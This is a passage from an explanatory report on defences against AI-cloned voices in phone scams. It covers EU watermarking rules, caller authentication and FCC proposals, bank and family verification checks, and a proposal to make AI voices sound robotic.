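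Live calls may be exempt from the marking rule. The Commission allows an exemption for real-time content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know the content is artificial. OpenAI's use of SynthID would make it difficult to argue that marking live speech is technically infeasible, though a company could still argue that its mark doesn't survive the phone network.

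A phone could in principle check every incoming voice automatically and display a warning. This would work best if one detector recognised every company's watermark. The Code of Practice includes a commitment to make watermark detectors work together from 2 February 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Commission would like detection to run on people's own devices, which would keep their calls private. But the Code is voluntary, and criminals can choose models that leave no watermark.

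Software can also look for signs of synthesis in unmarked speech. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that such methods are not yet considered reliable enough, and that no single marking technique meets all the Act's requirements. The Code therefore recommends several layers, such as a watermark combined with metadata (information stored alongside the sound). An ordinary phone call transmits the sound but not the file's metadata, so only the watermark remains.

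### Checking who is calling

Call authentication checks the phone number and ignores the voice. The American system, STIR/SHAKEN, works in three steps:

1. The caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the call. The signature indicates whether the company knows the customer and whether that customer has the right to use the number.
2. The signature travels through the network with the call.
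3. The recipient's phone company verifies it, and can label or block a suspicious call.

Caller ID signatures make it harder to display a false number. The 2019 phone-scam experiments showed that false caller ID helps scammers, and it was the reason for the $6 million fine over the fake Biden call. But a scammer can rent a genuine number and receive a valid signature. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system can show that a number may be false without showing who is calling. Some older telephone equipment also can't carry the signatures.

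In that October 2025 document, the FCC proposed measures against illegal calls from abroad and proposed that phone companies give people a verified caller name. Seeing a real bank's name on the screen would help customers more than seeing a number they don't recognise. In the same package, the FCC proposed relaxing some existing protections, including the rule on abandoned calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*.

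In 2026 the FCC made further proposals aimed at the companies that let illegal calls into the network. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, complained that some phone companies where calls originate do too little to vet their customers. In May the agency proposed that phone companies also examine the companies that pass calls to them. In July it proposed stricter entry rules for its Robocall Mitigation Database. Phone companies may accept calls only from providers listed in the database, so removal effectively cuts a company off from American networks (FCC, 2026).

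This approach works equally well against human and AI callers. The main objections are that stricter checks also burden small phone companies and honest callers, and that dishonest providers can return under a new name. People will also trust a displayed name more if it is verified, so a criminal who obtains a verified name fraudulently will gain more from it.

Banks could also check who was calling by recognising the customer's voice, but cloning has made this much less safe. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at a British bank. A bank can still use a familiar voice as one of several clues to a caller's identity, but shouldn't accept it as proof on its own.

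Customers need a way to check that a call from their bank is genuine. The British bank Monzo shows in its app whether a member of staff is currently on the phone to the customer. People in the UK can also hang up and dial 159, which connects them to most large banks. Both checks fail if the scammer persuades the victim to stay on the line, for instance by claiming that the bank's staff are involved in the fraud. Banks can guard against this by delaying unusual payments, though this also inconveniences customers who are paying a builder or buying a car.

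Families can check a suspicious call by calling back on a known number or asking for an agreed codeword. Scammers posing as a daughter try to prevent the callback by saying that her phone is broken or that the police have taken it. A codeword avoids that problem but works poorly for someone with dementia. It also has to stay secret, so a pet's name that appears on social media won't do. Practising once or twice would probably help, because asking a crying relative for a codeword is awkward.

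### Voices that sound artificial

A spoken disclosure lasts a few seconds and is easy to miss. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed a signal that continues for as long as the AI speaks. Every AI voice would pass through a ring modulator, a simple effect that combines the voice with a low, steady wave. Film and television producers have long used this effect for robot voices. The two suggested a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a minimum strength of 20%, so that the voice always sounds like a machine's but the words stay easy to understand.

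The signal has several advantages over the other safeguards. It lasts for the whole call, needs no screen or special software, and makes sense to somebody who joins late or speaks another language. It also barely changes response latency, so blind users and others who depend on speech could still benefit from smooth turn-taking.

Criminals would leave out the robotic effect that Schneier and Raghavan propose. If all legitimate AI products used it, people would take a natural voice as evidence of a human caller, and an unmodified AI voice would fool them more easily than it does now. The proposal could therefore reduce misplaced trust in legitimate products while making some fraud easier. Spoken disclosures and watermarks have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because fewer people take their absence as evidence that a caller is human.

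Companies also have a commercial reason to resist robotic-sounding voices. Google tried a plainly digital voice for Duplex but kept the human-sounding one. A robotic voice may put people off useful calls, such as a reminder about an operation, as well as unwanted sales calls. Distorting the voice could also make speech harder to follow for people with poor hearing.

The proposal would be unfair to people who can't speak and use a synthetic voice to say their own words. Forcing them to sound like robots would be cruel and would mislead listeners about who was talking. The European Commission already exempts assistive technology from the EU's marking rules if it only turns a disabled person's own input into speech, and this includes customised synthetic voices. A rule on robotic voices could copy that exemption, though a phone company would have no easy way to tell such a caller from an AI.

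Nobody seems to have tested the idea on real calls. A company with an AI booking agent could randomly give half of its callers the modified voice, then compare how many in each group hung up, completed a booking, or could say afterwards that they had spoken to a machine.
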